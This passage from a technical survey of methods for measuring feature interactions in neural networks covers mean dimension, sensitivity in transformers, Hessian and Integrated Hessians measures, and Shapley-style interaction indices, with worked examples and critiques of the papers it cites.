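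A larger main effect can also hide a common interaction. The function 10x₁ + x₂x₃ has a mean dimension of 102/101, or about 1.01. If x₁ is constant in some application, all the remaining variation comes from the interaction.

### Comparing image classifiers

Hoyt and Owen drew pixels independently, but the pixels of real photographs are strongly dependent. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo tried to reduce this problem in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022), which compares classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their features were principal components, combinations of pixel values that are uncorrelated across the photographs. They redrew a component by copying its value from another photograph. The output was the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

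| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18% |

LeNet-5 is a small network with two convolutional layers, while the other two have more than 100 layers each. In a second comparison, among ResNets, the mean dimension rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, then changed little, to 8.06 with 101 layers and 7.80 with 152. The mean dimension also increased during training. These figures can't be compared with those for the digit classifier because the features, output and distribution all differ.

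They are not strictly mean dimensions either. When Hahn and colleagues applied the method to individual layers of LeNet-5, some layers had averages as low as 0.79, which is impossible if the features are independent. Dependence can produce such values even in simple functions. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, +1 or −1, then x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 4. Redrawing each feature separately gives two unnormalised indices of 1, so the ratio is ½. Principal components rule out this case because they are uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent, as when two components tend to be large in the same photographs. The first layer of LeNet-5 had an average of 0.999 because it is linear, and for a linear function uncorrelated features are enough to make the ratio 1.

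The method works well when the features are independent. The Ishigami function has one interaction, between two features, which accounts for 0.244 of its variance, so its mean dimension is 1.244. Hahn and colleagues estimated 1.241 for a network trained on that function. They also tested untrained networks with 200 independent, normally distributed inputs. The mean dimension of these networks averaged 1.86 with the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and 1.05 with the smoother tanh.

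### A peak where the network just fits its training data

*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* avoids the problem of dependence by setting each input feature to +1 or −1 independently, whatever data the network was trained on. The paper tracks the resulting quantity, the Boolean mean dimension, as networks become wider. In a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, each with some deliberately wrong labels, the Boolean mean dimension and the test error both peaked near the width at which the network could just fit all its training data, then fell as the network became wider.

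The paper also measured the robustness of two-layer networks of different widths by counting how many randomly chosen pixels had to have their signs flipped before a correct prediction changed. The networks with the highest Boolean mean dimension needed the fewest flips. This does not show that interactions made them fragile, because even an additive network, whose mean dimension is always 1, can need many flips or few depending on how close its outputs are to the decision boundary.

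Since the mean dimension is a ratio, it could peak because total sensitivity rises or because variance falls. The paper's mathematical model helps to answer this. The model is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, and the simplest case has an activation function such as tanh, for which f(−x) = −f(x). Its output then has a linear part, with variance A, and a remainder, with variance B, that consists of interactions of order 3 or higher. The paper's formula for the mean dimension can be written as

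(A + mB) / (A + B)

where m is the average order of the remainder and depends only on the activation function. Multiplying all the trained weights by a constant changes A and B by the same factor, so it does not affect the ratio. In this model, a peak means that interactions have taken up a larger share of the variance. Total sensitivity and variance could both have risen or both have fallen.

For the trained networks, the paper reports only the ratio of total sensitivity to variance, so a high value could reflect either a large total sensitivity or a small variance. The digit classifier's probability of a 1, for example, had a high ratio without a large total sensitivity because it hardly varied. Reporting the two quantities separately would distinguish these cases.

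The model's mean dimension can also peak without overfitting. With a large training set, it has a second peak where the width equals the number of input features, but the test error has no peak there. The paper attributes this peak to the random first layer, which at that width makes the trained weights grow faster than the output variance. When the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) was chosen to minimise the test error at each width, the error fell steadily but the mean dimension still peaked.

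### Average sensitivity in transformers

Research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, usually reports the numerator alone. For a yes-or-no function of a string of bits, the sensitivity at one input is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs, and it equals the total sensitivity if the answers are written as +1 and −1. Redrawing a bit flips it half the time, and a changed answer differs by 2, so for each bit Jansen's formula gives ½ × ½ × 2² = 1 times the probability that flipping the bit changes the answer.

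A low average sensitivity does not imply low-order terms. The AND of ten bits is +1 only when all ten are on. Flipping any bit changes the output at that input, and flipping the one off bit changes it at each of the ten inputs with a single bit off. The average sensitivity is therefore 20/1,024, or about 0.02. Dividing by the variance, which is only about 0.004, gives a mean dimension of about 5. A function that returns its first bit has a higher average sensitivity, 1, but a mean dimension of only 1.

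*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared the average sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. The networks had random weights and were tested mostly on strings of 20 bits. The transformers' average sensitivity was usually lower. Because this measure is not divided by the variance, the result could mean either that the transformers computed lower-order functions or that they gave nearly the same answer to every string.

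This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both types of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no errors. The transformers again ended with lower average sensitivity. About half of the labels were positive, so neither type could give the same answer to every training string, though either could still give mostly one answer on other strings.

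Untrained networks are also an unreliable guide to trained ones. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, the mean dimension of a 56-layer ResNet had a variance of 792 across 30 random initialisations, but only 0.04 after training.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights of a highly sensitive transformer tend to produce a much less sensitive function. This is one explanation for the preference, since training is unlikely to find such weights even where they exist. The standard example of a highly sensitive function is parity, which indicates whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so parity's average sensitivity is the length of the string, N.

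Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study an important property that the average leaves out, the number of strings at which no single flip changes the answer. They prove that a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and random weights has, with probability 1, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings once the input length N is large enough. With D = 65 and L = 2, the bound is N¹¹. For long inputs, almost no choice of weights gives a function with fewer such strings than the bound.

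| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings where no flip matters | Excluded for long inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Majority of the bits | grows as √N | about 2ᴺ | No |
| Parity | N | 0 | Yes |

The result rules out learning the first-bit function, which has no interactions, but not majority, which has many. So interactions are not what makes a function unlearnable in this sense. At the moderate lengths Kövér and colleagues tested, however, transformers learned both first-bit and majority but failed on parity, as average sensitivity would suggest.

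The measurements on language models are less direct. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) changed several symbols of a prompt at once and checked whether the predicted next token changed. Changing 5% of the symbols never changed the prediction, except in two of the models. Changes near the end of the prompt had the most effect. Because the symbols were changed together, the results combine main effects with interactions.

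Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, used gradients to measure the influence of each token in texts of 256 tokens. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, between 5 and 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. Together, these tokens, which typically included the first and last, accounted for at least half of it. The paper compares their number with a theoretical limit of 1,024, but no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. The result does not show whether the influential tokens act separately or jointly.

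Haris and colleagues propose a different measure, noise stability, which perturbs all the inputs at once. Noise stability is the average product of the network's outputs for an input and a noisy copy of it. If the correlation between the two inputs is ρ, a term of degree k contributes ρᵏ times its mean square, so high-degree terms contribute little. A network with high noise stability must therefore have most of its mean square in low-degree terms. For the four language models Haris and colleagues tested, noise stability gave a tighter upper limit than average sensitivity did on the contribution of terms of degree 15 or higher. The limit was about half as large for BERT and a tenth as large for RoBERTa.

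For continuous inputs, however, a term's degree can exceed its order. The term x₁² has degree 2 but order 1, because it involves only one feature, so noise stability depends on curvature as well as interactions. The limits are also fractions of the output's mean square, which includes the square of its mean. Adding a large constant to the output would therefore make a network appear simpler without changing its interactions.

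## Measuring interactions with second derivatives

Estimating the variance of an interaction takes many runs with resampled features. For smooth functions, derivatives are an alternative. The derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the effect of a very small change in x₁, per unit of change. If x₁ and x₂ interact, this effect depends on x₂, so the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, is nonzero for some inputs. This derivative is a local version of the mixed difference.

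### From the mixed difference to the Hessian

Moving x₁ from a to a′ changes the output by the integral of ∂f/∂x₁ between those values. The mixed difference is this change at x₂ = b′ minus the same change at x₂ = b. As x₂ moves from b to b′, ∂f/∂x₁ changes by the integral of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂. Combining the two steps gives

f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b) = ∫∫ (∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂) dx₁ dx₂

where the integral covers the rectangle whose corners are the four points. In the running example, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The square from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1) has an area of 4, so the mixed difference is 4.

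The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. Its off-diagonal entries measure interactions between pairs of features, and its diagonal entries, such as ∂²f/∂x₁², measure the curvature of a single feature's effect. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) measures interactions among three or more features by differentiating once with respect to each.

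### The Hessian at a single point

The simplest measure is the Hessian entry at the input of interest, but it can miss a strong interaction a short distance away. Take f = tanh(10x₁) · tanh(10x₂), where tanh rises from −1 to +1 and is almost flat except near zero. At the four points where each feature is +1 or −1, this function nearly equals x₁x₂, so its mixed difference is about 4. But its mixed derivative is large only near the origin, and at (+1, +1) it is less than 10⁻¹⁴. Janizek and colleagues describe the same problem in their XOR network, which is flat around every data point, so all Hessian entries there are zero.

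A mixed second derivative can also be large when the interaction is negligible. Adding 0.001 sin(100x₁) sin(100x₂) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but changes its mixed derivative by up to 10. A trained network could contain a term like this without predicting noticeably worse.

### Averaging over the data

Averaging the entry over many inputs makes it depend less on any one point, but positive and negative values can cancel. This happens in x₁x₂x₃, as it does with mixed differences, because the mixed derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which can be positive or negative. Averaging absolute values or squares prevents the cancellation. But the entries of a fitted network are rarely exactly zero, so these averages also give positive scores to pairs that do not interact in the data.

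*Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2020) proposes a compromise. It clusters the inputs into groups, averages the Hessian entry within each group, and then averages the absolute values of the results, weighted by group size. This gives the absolute value of the overall mean when there is only one group, and the mean absolute value when each input has its own group. For x₁x₂x₃, two groups divided by the sign of x₃ are enough to reveal the interaction between x₁ and x₂. More groups mean fewer missed interactions but more false alarms, so Cui and colleagues add groups only until the ranking of pairs stops changing.

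They also prove that, for functions with bounded slopes, the error in this measure is at most proportional to the model's prediction error. The rectangle formula shows why in a simple case. If two features are uniformly distributed over a rectangle, the average mixed derivative is the mixed difference of the function's values at the corners, divided by the area. If the model is off by at most ε at each corner, the mixed difference is off by at most 4ε, and the average mixed derivative is off by at most 4ε divided by the area. Smaller groups cover smaller areas, so the guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows.

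To estimate uncertainty, Cui and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set. They compute the measure for many sampled sets of weights and call an interaction significant if the mean is more than two standard deviations above zero. Because the measure can't be negative, errors alone give it a positive mean. If the errors in different groups were independent, equally large and normally distributed around zero, a pair of features that doesn't interact would look significant with only three groups of equal size. In practice, all groups depend on the same weights, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the problem less severe.

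Lerman and colleagues average over only four inputs: the three closest to the data's mean, minimum and mode, and one chosen at random. This saves computation, which matters for high-order derivatives, but four points can easily miss an interaction confined to a small region.

### An upper bound on the variance of an interaction

The mean square of the entry limits how much variance the interaction can have. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, call it the crossed derivative-based measure and credit it to Friedman and Popescu:

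ν₁₂ = E[(∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂)²]

The bound comes from the Poincaré inequality. If a function h of one feature averages to zero, its variance is at most C · E[h′(x)²], where the constant C depends only on the feature's distribution. C is (b − a)²/π² for a uniform distribution on [a, b] and σ² for a normal distribution with variance σ².

Roustant (2013), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for interactions*, applies the inequality twice. Let g be the sum of all terms in the variance decomposition that involve both x₁ and x₂, including those of higher order. With independent features, g averages to zero over x₁, so its variance is at most C₁ · E[(∂g/∂x₁)²]. The derivative ∂g/∂x₁ averages to zero over x₂, so a second application brings in C₂ and the mixed derivative of g. The remaining terms of f lack x₁ or x₂ and have no mixed derivative, so g and f have the same one. Therefore

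variance of g ≤ C₁C₂ν₁₂

For x₁x₂ with standard normal features, the variance and the bound are both 1. With features uniform on [−1, 1], the variance is 1/9 (about 0.11) and the bound is 16/π⁴ (about 0.16).

Roustant tested the bound on a function of six uniformly distributed features. The function adds the sine of a weighted sum of three features to the cosine of a weighted sum of the other three. Nine of the 15 pairs of features do not interact, and for these the bound was exactly zero. For the other six pairs, it was between 2 and 2.4 times the true value.

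The bound is suited to ruling out interactions, but Roustant warns against using it to rank them. Rapid variation raises the bound without making the interaction larger. For example, if two features are uniform on [0, 1], cos(kπx₁) cos(kπx₂) has a variance of ¼ for every positive whole number k, but its bound is k⁴/4, which is 81 times the variance when k = 3.

The main advantage of the crossed measure is that it needs fewer runs. With N base inputs and d features, estimating the variance of g directly for every pair takes N(d + 1 + d(d − 1)/2) runs. The crossed measure takes only N(d + 1) if each run also supplies the gradient, which backpropagation does for neural networks with little extra computation. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 785N runs instead of 307,721N.

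### Integrated Hessians

The measures so far describe a function over a whole distribution. Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain a single prediction, so they applied Integrated Gradients to itself. Integrated Gradients gives feature i the score

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This score is itself a function of x, so it has an Integrated Gradients score of its own for each feature j, written Γᵢⱼ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is the part of feature i's score that the method assigns to feature j.

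To derive a formula for two different features, first differentiate φᵢ with respect to xⱼ. Raising xⱼ by a small amount moves the point at fraction α of the path by only α times as much, so a factor α appears beside the mixed derivative. The second integral then evaluates this result at x′ + β(x − x′), for β from 0 to 1. There, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) shrinks to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the path covers only the fraction β of the original one. Together these steps give

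Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

For i = j, xᵢ also appears in front of the first integral, so the product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

The scores from Integrated Gradients sum to f(x) − f(x′). Applying this property twice shows that the entries Γᵢⱼ for a given i sum to φᵢ, and that all the entries sum to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues read the diagonal entries as main effects and the off-diagonal ones as interactions. This reading is correct for additive functions, for which Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) show in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that every off-diagonal entry is zero and each diagonal entry is the feature's whole effect, even if that effect is nonlinear.

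When a function has interactions, the diagonal entries can include part of them. Take f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero. The mixed derivative is 1 and αβ integrates to ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both x₁x₂/4. At the point αβx, ∂f/∂x₁ is αβx₂. Multiplying by x₁ and integrating gives x₁x₂/4 for the first term of Γ₁₁, and the second term is zero. By symmetry, Γ₂₂ is also x₁x₂/4. The four entries sum to x₁x₂, as they should, but the diagonal entries contain half of it even though f is a pure interaction.

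*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the general rule for products of powers, which follows because Integrated Gradients splits such a product in proportion to its exponents. For x₁x₂², x₁ gets one third and x₂ gets two thirds. Applying the split again gives diagonal entries of 1/9 and 4/9 of the product, leaving 4/9 for the pair. The paper's remedy is to compute the separate effects of single features and pairs directly and use Integrated Hessians only for the remaining effects, which involve three or more features.

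Butler and colleagues extend the method to third order by applying Integrated Gradients three times. On a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, fitted to 500 simulated samples, this recovered the expected pattern of three-way interactions. However, it can understate their size. The output of x₁x₂x₃ comes entirely from a three-way interaction, but the six entries that involve all three features each get 1/27 of it, or 2/9 in total.

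Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, attribute the leakage to both features moving together along the path. Their alternative keeps feature i at its actual value and measures how feature i's score changes when other features return to the baseline. For x₁ + x₁x₂², this gives the first feature a separate effect of exactly x₁ and the second a separate effect of zero.

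Integrated Hessians can also miss interactions because it only uses second derivatives on the path to the input. Its two integrals reduce to one, which weights a Hessian entry at fraction t of the way to the input by −t ln t. This weight is largest at about 37% of the way and zero at the input itself. For example, if f is the square of max(0, x₁ − x₂ − ½), the output is ¼ at (1, 0) and zero at the other three corners of the unit square, so the mixed difference is −¼. But x₁ equals x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the function is flat there, so every entry of Integrated Hessians is zero.

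### Networks made of straight pieces

The common activation function ReLU, max(0, x), consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. The network's second derivatives are zero within each piece and undefined where pieces meet, and a randomly chosen input almost never lies on such a boundary. Hessian measures therefore detect no interactions in these networks.

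Second derivatives miss the interaction in max(0, x₁ + x₂). If both features are uniform on [−1, 1], the interaction has a variance of 2/45, or about 0.044, which is a fifth of the total variance. The mixed derivative is zero at almost every point, which would make the upper bound zero. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the second derivatives exist and have a finite mean square. A ReLU network can therefore have interactions even when the computed bound is zero.

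Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, in the trained network before computing the Hessian. Softplus rounds off ReLU's corner, and a larger β makes the bend sharper. The replacement requires no retraining, and they cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that it barely changes a network's outputs and first-order scores. The choice of β still matters, as the same example shows.

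| Activation | Mixed difference from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1) | Mean square of the mixed derivative | Upper bound on interaction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 (not valid) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.87 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.99 | 8.30 | 1.36 |

With β = 1, the smoothed function has less than half of the original mixed difference, so the measures describe a noticeably different function. With β = 100, the smoothed function nearly matches the original, but the upper bound is about six times the total output variance of 0.22. The mixed derivative is concentrated in a ridge along the original function's corner. As β grows, this ridge becomes narrower and higher, and the integral of the mixed derivative converges while the integral of its square keeps growing.

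Integrated Hessians uses the derivative without squaring it, so its entries converge. For the path from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1), the off-diagonal entry approaches 0.35. However, a limited number of points is more likely to miss a narrow ridge. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that a number of points proportional to dβ²/ε keeps the error below ε. In their experiments, fewer than 300 points, and often about 50, were enough for the entries to sum approximately to the change in output.

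Lerman and colleagues use GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, when the network predicts a number. For classifiers, they rely on the final softmax to make the output differentiable. But if the layers below use ReLU, the Hessian contains only the curvature of softmax and omits the effect of the joins between ReLU's linear pieces. ArchDetect, a method that Janizek and colleagues used for comparison, squares mixed differences between the input and the baseline instead of taking derivatives, so it works on unmodified ReLU networks.

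### Tests of Integrated Hessians

On simulated data with known pair interactions, Integrated Hessians ranked the interactions better than four methods that need less computation, including the Hessian at the input, and about as well as two indices based on Shapley values. It was also much faster than those indices. Janizek and colleagues estimated that one of the indices would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even with a rough approximation.

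The choice of baseline affected the results. On one simulated dataset, averaging over many baselines worked better than using any single one, and drawing them from the training data worked best.

In DistilBERT's sentiment predictions, "painfully" had a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny" in the phrase "painfully funny". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacted negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interacted positively with one another. Janizek and colleagues explain this as saturation, meaning that each further negative word lowers the rating by less than it would alone. These readings are plausible, but no one knows the true interactions in such a model.

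One experiment on leukaemia drugs used 12,362 measurements of how a patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs. The most important feature was whether the pair included venetoclax, but its effect varied widely. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with artemisinin. Separate experimental data confirmed that the two drugs do less together than their individual effects suggest. The agreement supports both the network's prediction and the explanation, so it does not test the measure alone.

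### Second-order methods for language models

A language model represents each token as a vector, so the interaction between two tokens is a block of Hessian entries. A text of 256 tokens with 768 numbers each has 196,608 input values and a Hessian with almost 39 billion entries. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) multiply the Hessian of the next token's log-probability by random vectors, which can be done without constructing the full Hessian.

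For each token, HETA multiplies the Hessian by a random vector that is nonzero only in that token's positions, and keeps only those positions of the product. The resulting score measures curvature within one token's vector. It leaves out interactions between tokens because the information about them is in the discarded positions. HETA then combines this score with attention patterns and the effect of masking the token.

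Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA outperforms nine other methods at giving weight to the relevant part of a text, with scores from 4.25 to 5.10 across four models. But they define the score as the difference between two parts of a total of 1, so it cannot exceed 1 for non-negative weights like HETA's. The reported scores must be on some other scale, and they do not measure the effect of the Hessian part separately.

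Baniecki and colleagues measure interactions between tokens in Google's Gemma 3 without using second derivatives. They use AttnLRP, which scores tokens by passing relevance backwards through the network, and record how one token's score changes when they mask another. The effect can depend on which token they mask. In a medical prompt, masking "embolism" lowered the score of "pulmonary", but masking "pulmonary" raised the score of "embolism". They describe their language-model results as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts, and do not establish how accurately the method measures interactions in these models.

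## Measuring interactions by removing features

Many features, such as a word in a review, are either present or absent, and a derivative gives little information about them. Another family of measures is based on removing features from a single input and recording how the output changes. Let v(S) be the network's output when it receives only the features in the set S. With d features there are 2ᵈ such sets, from the empty set ∅ to the complete input. This makes v a function of d on/off variables, and its mixed differences measure interactions. The notation comes from game theory, where v(S) is the amount that the players in S can earn together.

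### What "removed" can mean

A network needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) describes three ways to do this. The first uses a fixed baseline value. The second draws the missing values from the data, regardless of the kept values, and averages the output over many draws. The third does the same but draws only from cases that match the kept values. The second and third methods are equivalent if the features are independent.

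A feature can also be the value of a neuron in an earlier layer. Removing it means overwriting that value while the network runs, for example with zero or with its average. The same approach works for SAE features.

The choice affects the size of the interaction. In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, take the input (+1, +1):

| Replacement | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Mixed difference |
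|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average over independent draws | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With the baseline, each feature moves by 2, from −1 to +1. With averaging, each feature moves by only 1, from a mean of 0 to +1, so the interaction is a quarter as large and equals the pair term of the variance decomposition at this input.

Matching the kept values can create an interaction in an additive function. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value and the function is 2x₁ + x₂. Keeping either feature at +1 also fixes the other, so v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are all 3, while v(∅) is 0. The mixed difference is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, which comes entirely from the correlation in the data.

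### One mixed difference, several averages

To measure the interaction between features i and j, choose a background T, which is a set of other features to keep, and compute

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The result can depend on T, so the main indices average it over all possible backgrounds. Each index gives the same weight to all backgrounds of the same size, and the indices differ only in how much weight each size gets. With five features, a background can contain up to three:

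| Index for a pair | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's mixed difference over backgrounds (the sets of other features that are kept), giving each background size the same total weight. The Banzhaf index weights every background equally, so middle sizes get more total weight because more backgrounds have them. The Banzhaf index is therefore the average mixed difference when each other feature is kept independently with probability ½, which is four times the pair's Fourier coefficient if kept and removed are written as +1 and −1.

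*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) adds the features in a random order and computes the mixed difference on the set that comes before both i and j. This set is usually small, so the index gives more weight to small backgrounds. A single feature's score is its effect when all other features are absent. With these definitions, the scores of all features and pairs sum to v of the complete input minus v(∅). The Shapley interaction index lacks this property because its pair scores are added to the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to that total.

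Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a prediction problem. They approximate v(S) by adding up a constant, a score for each feature in S and a score for each pair in S. The scores must be exact for the empty set and the complete input, and otherwise minimise a weighted sum of squared errors. A set of size s has a weight proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With single-feature scores only, this fit gives the Shapley values. With pairs, each pair score turns out to be an average of mixed differences with the weights in the table's last row. Giving every set the same weight, with no exact constraints, produces the Banzhaf pair scores instead.

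### A three-feature example

Let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if kept and 0 if removed. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this function with a general coefficient c in place of 6. The pair x₁ and x₂ has two possible backgrounds:

- With x₃ removed, the mixed difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.
- With x₃ kept, it is 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6.

For three features, the Shapley interaction, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap indices weight the two backgrounds equally, so the pair gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the empty background a weight of ⅔, so the pair gets ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 6 = 2.

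| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Adding all the features raises the output by 9. Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer the Shapley-Taylor scores because each feature gets its coefficient of 1 and the pairs share the remaining 6. They also consider correcting the Shapley values by subtracting half of each pair score. The corrected value is 1 − c/6 per feature (the paper prints 1 − c/3), which is zero here and negative for larger c. They object that a negative main effect does not fit the function. The objection also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same 1 − c/6.

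In return, Faith-Shap fits the intermediate outputs better. For sets of two features, whose output is 2, the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the Faith-Shap scores predict 3. Faith-Shap is also off by 1 for single features, where Shapley-Taylor is exact, but its total squared error is 6 rather than 12. Neither method's pair scores describe an interaction between two features alone, because the function's only interaction has order 3 and an explanation limited to pairs has to assign it to lower-order scores.

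### Indices that disagree about the sign

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which up to 11 people work on a task. A person working alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it. The mixed difference for two people is 1.9 when no one else is present, −1.1 when one other person is present, and −0.1 when two or more others are present.

| Index | Weight on the empty background | Weight on size 1 | Pair score |
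|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.045 | 0.082 | −0.091 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.114 |

Tsai and colleagues consider a score near −0.1 correct, since each pair reduces a group's performance by about that much. But the positive Shapley-Taylor score also reflects a real effect, because two people can do a task that neither can do alone. The sign depends on whether one cares about small groups or large ones.

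A score of zero does not rule out an interaction either. The majority function of three features is 1 if at least two are present. The mixed difference of any pair is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the pair's Shapley interaction index is zero, while its Shapley-Taylor index is ⅓. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair in a majority function.

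### The dispute over what an interaction score should measure

Researchers have disagreed about the purpose of these scores over the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Integrated Hessians gives the pairs of adjectives positive scores, although every adjective is negative. The Shapley-Taylor index does the same for "bad" and "awful". Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu argue in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* that such scores are useful for detecting interactions but not for explaining a prediction. They say a reader expects two negative words to have a negative score, and may conclude from a positive one that a working model is faulty.

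Their method, Archipelago, separates the two tasks. The first part, ArchDetect, computes each pair's mixed difference on two backgrounds, one with all the other features and one with none, and averages the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups. The second part, ArchAttribute, scores a group I by its total contribution when everything else is absent:

φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅)

The two kinds of score can have opposite signs. If a sentiment model's output is 0 with neither adjective, −3 with either one alone and −4 with both, the group's contribution is −4, which measures how much the two adjectives together lower the output. The mixed difference is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 2, which is positive because adding the second adjective lowers the output by only 1, instead of the 3 it would on its own.

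Janizek and colleagues reply that ArchAttribute does not measure interactions. They prove that if a group of features does not interact with any feature outside it, its ArchAttribute score equals its group Shapley value, which treats the whole group as one player. Adding the group then has the same effect on every background, so averaging over backgrounds does not change the score. They accept that group scores and interactions may both be of interest, but consider it a mistake to compare them as estimates of the same quantity.

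They also have evidence for saturation, their explanation of the positive scores. DistilBERT was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and only slightly more confident, at 99.84%, about the version with all four adjectives.

Tsang and colleagues compared each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores with human sentiment ratings of phrases. For a BERT model, the correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. This supports ArchAttribute as a measure of what a phrase contributes. It is weak evidence against the other two methods, because people rated the sentiment of the whole phrase, not how much it differs from the sum of its words' sentiments.

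Only the departure from additivity can be used to divide a response into main effects and interactions. A group's contribution includes the main effects of its features, so ranking groups by contribution can put a weak interaction between two important features above a strong one between minor features.

### Fixing the size of the background

Averaging over all backgrounds hides how an interaction depends on context. Multi-order interactions keep this information by averaging the mixed difference only over backgrounds of exactly m features:

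I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over all T with m features

"Order" here means the size of the background. The plain average of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over all m from 0 to d − 2 is the Shapley interaction index.

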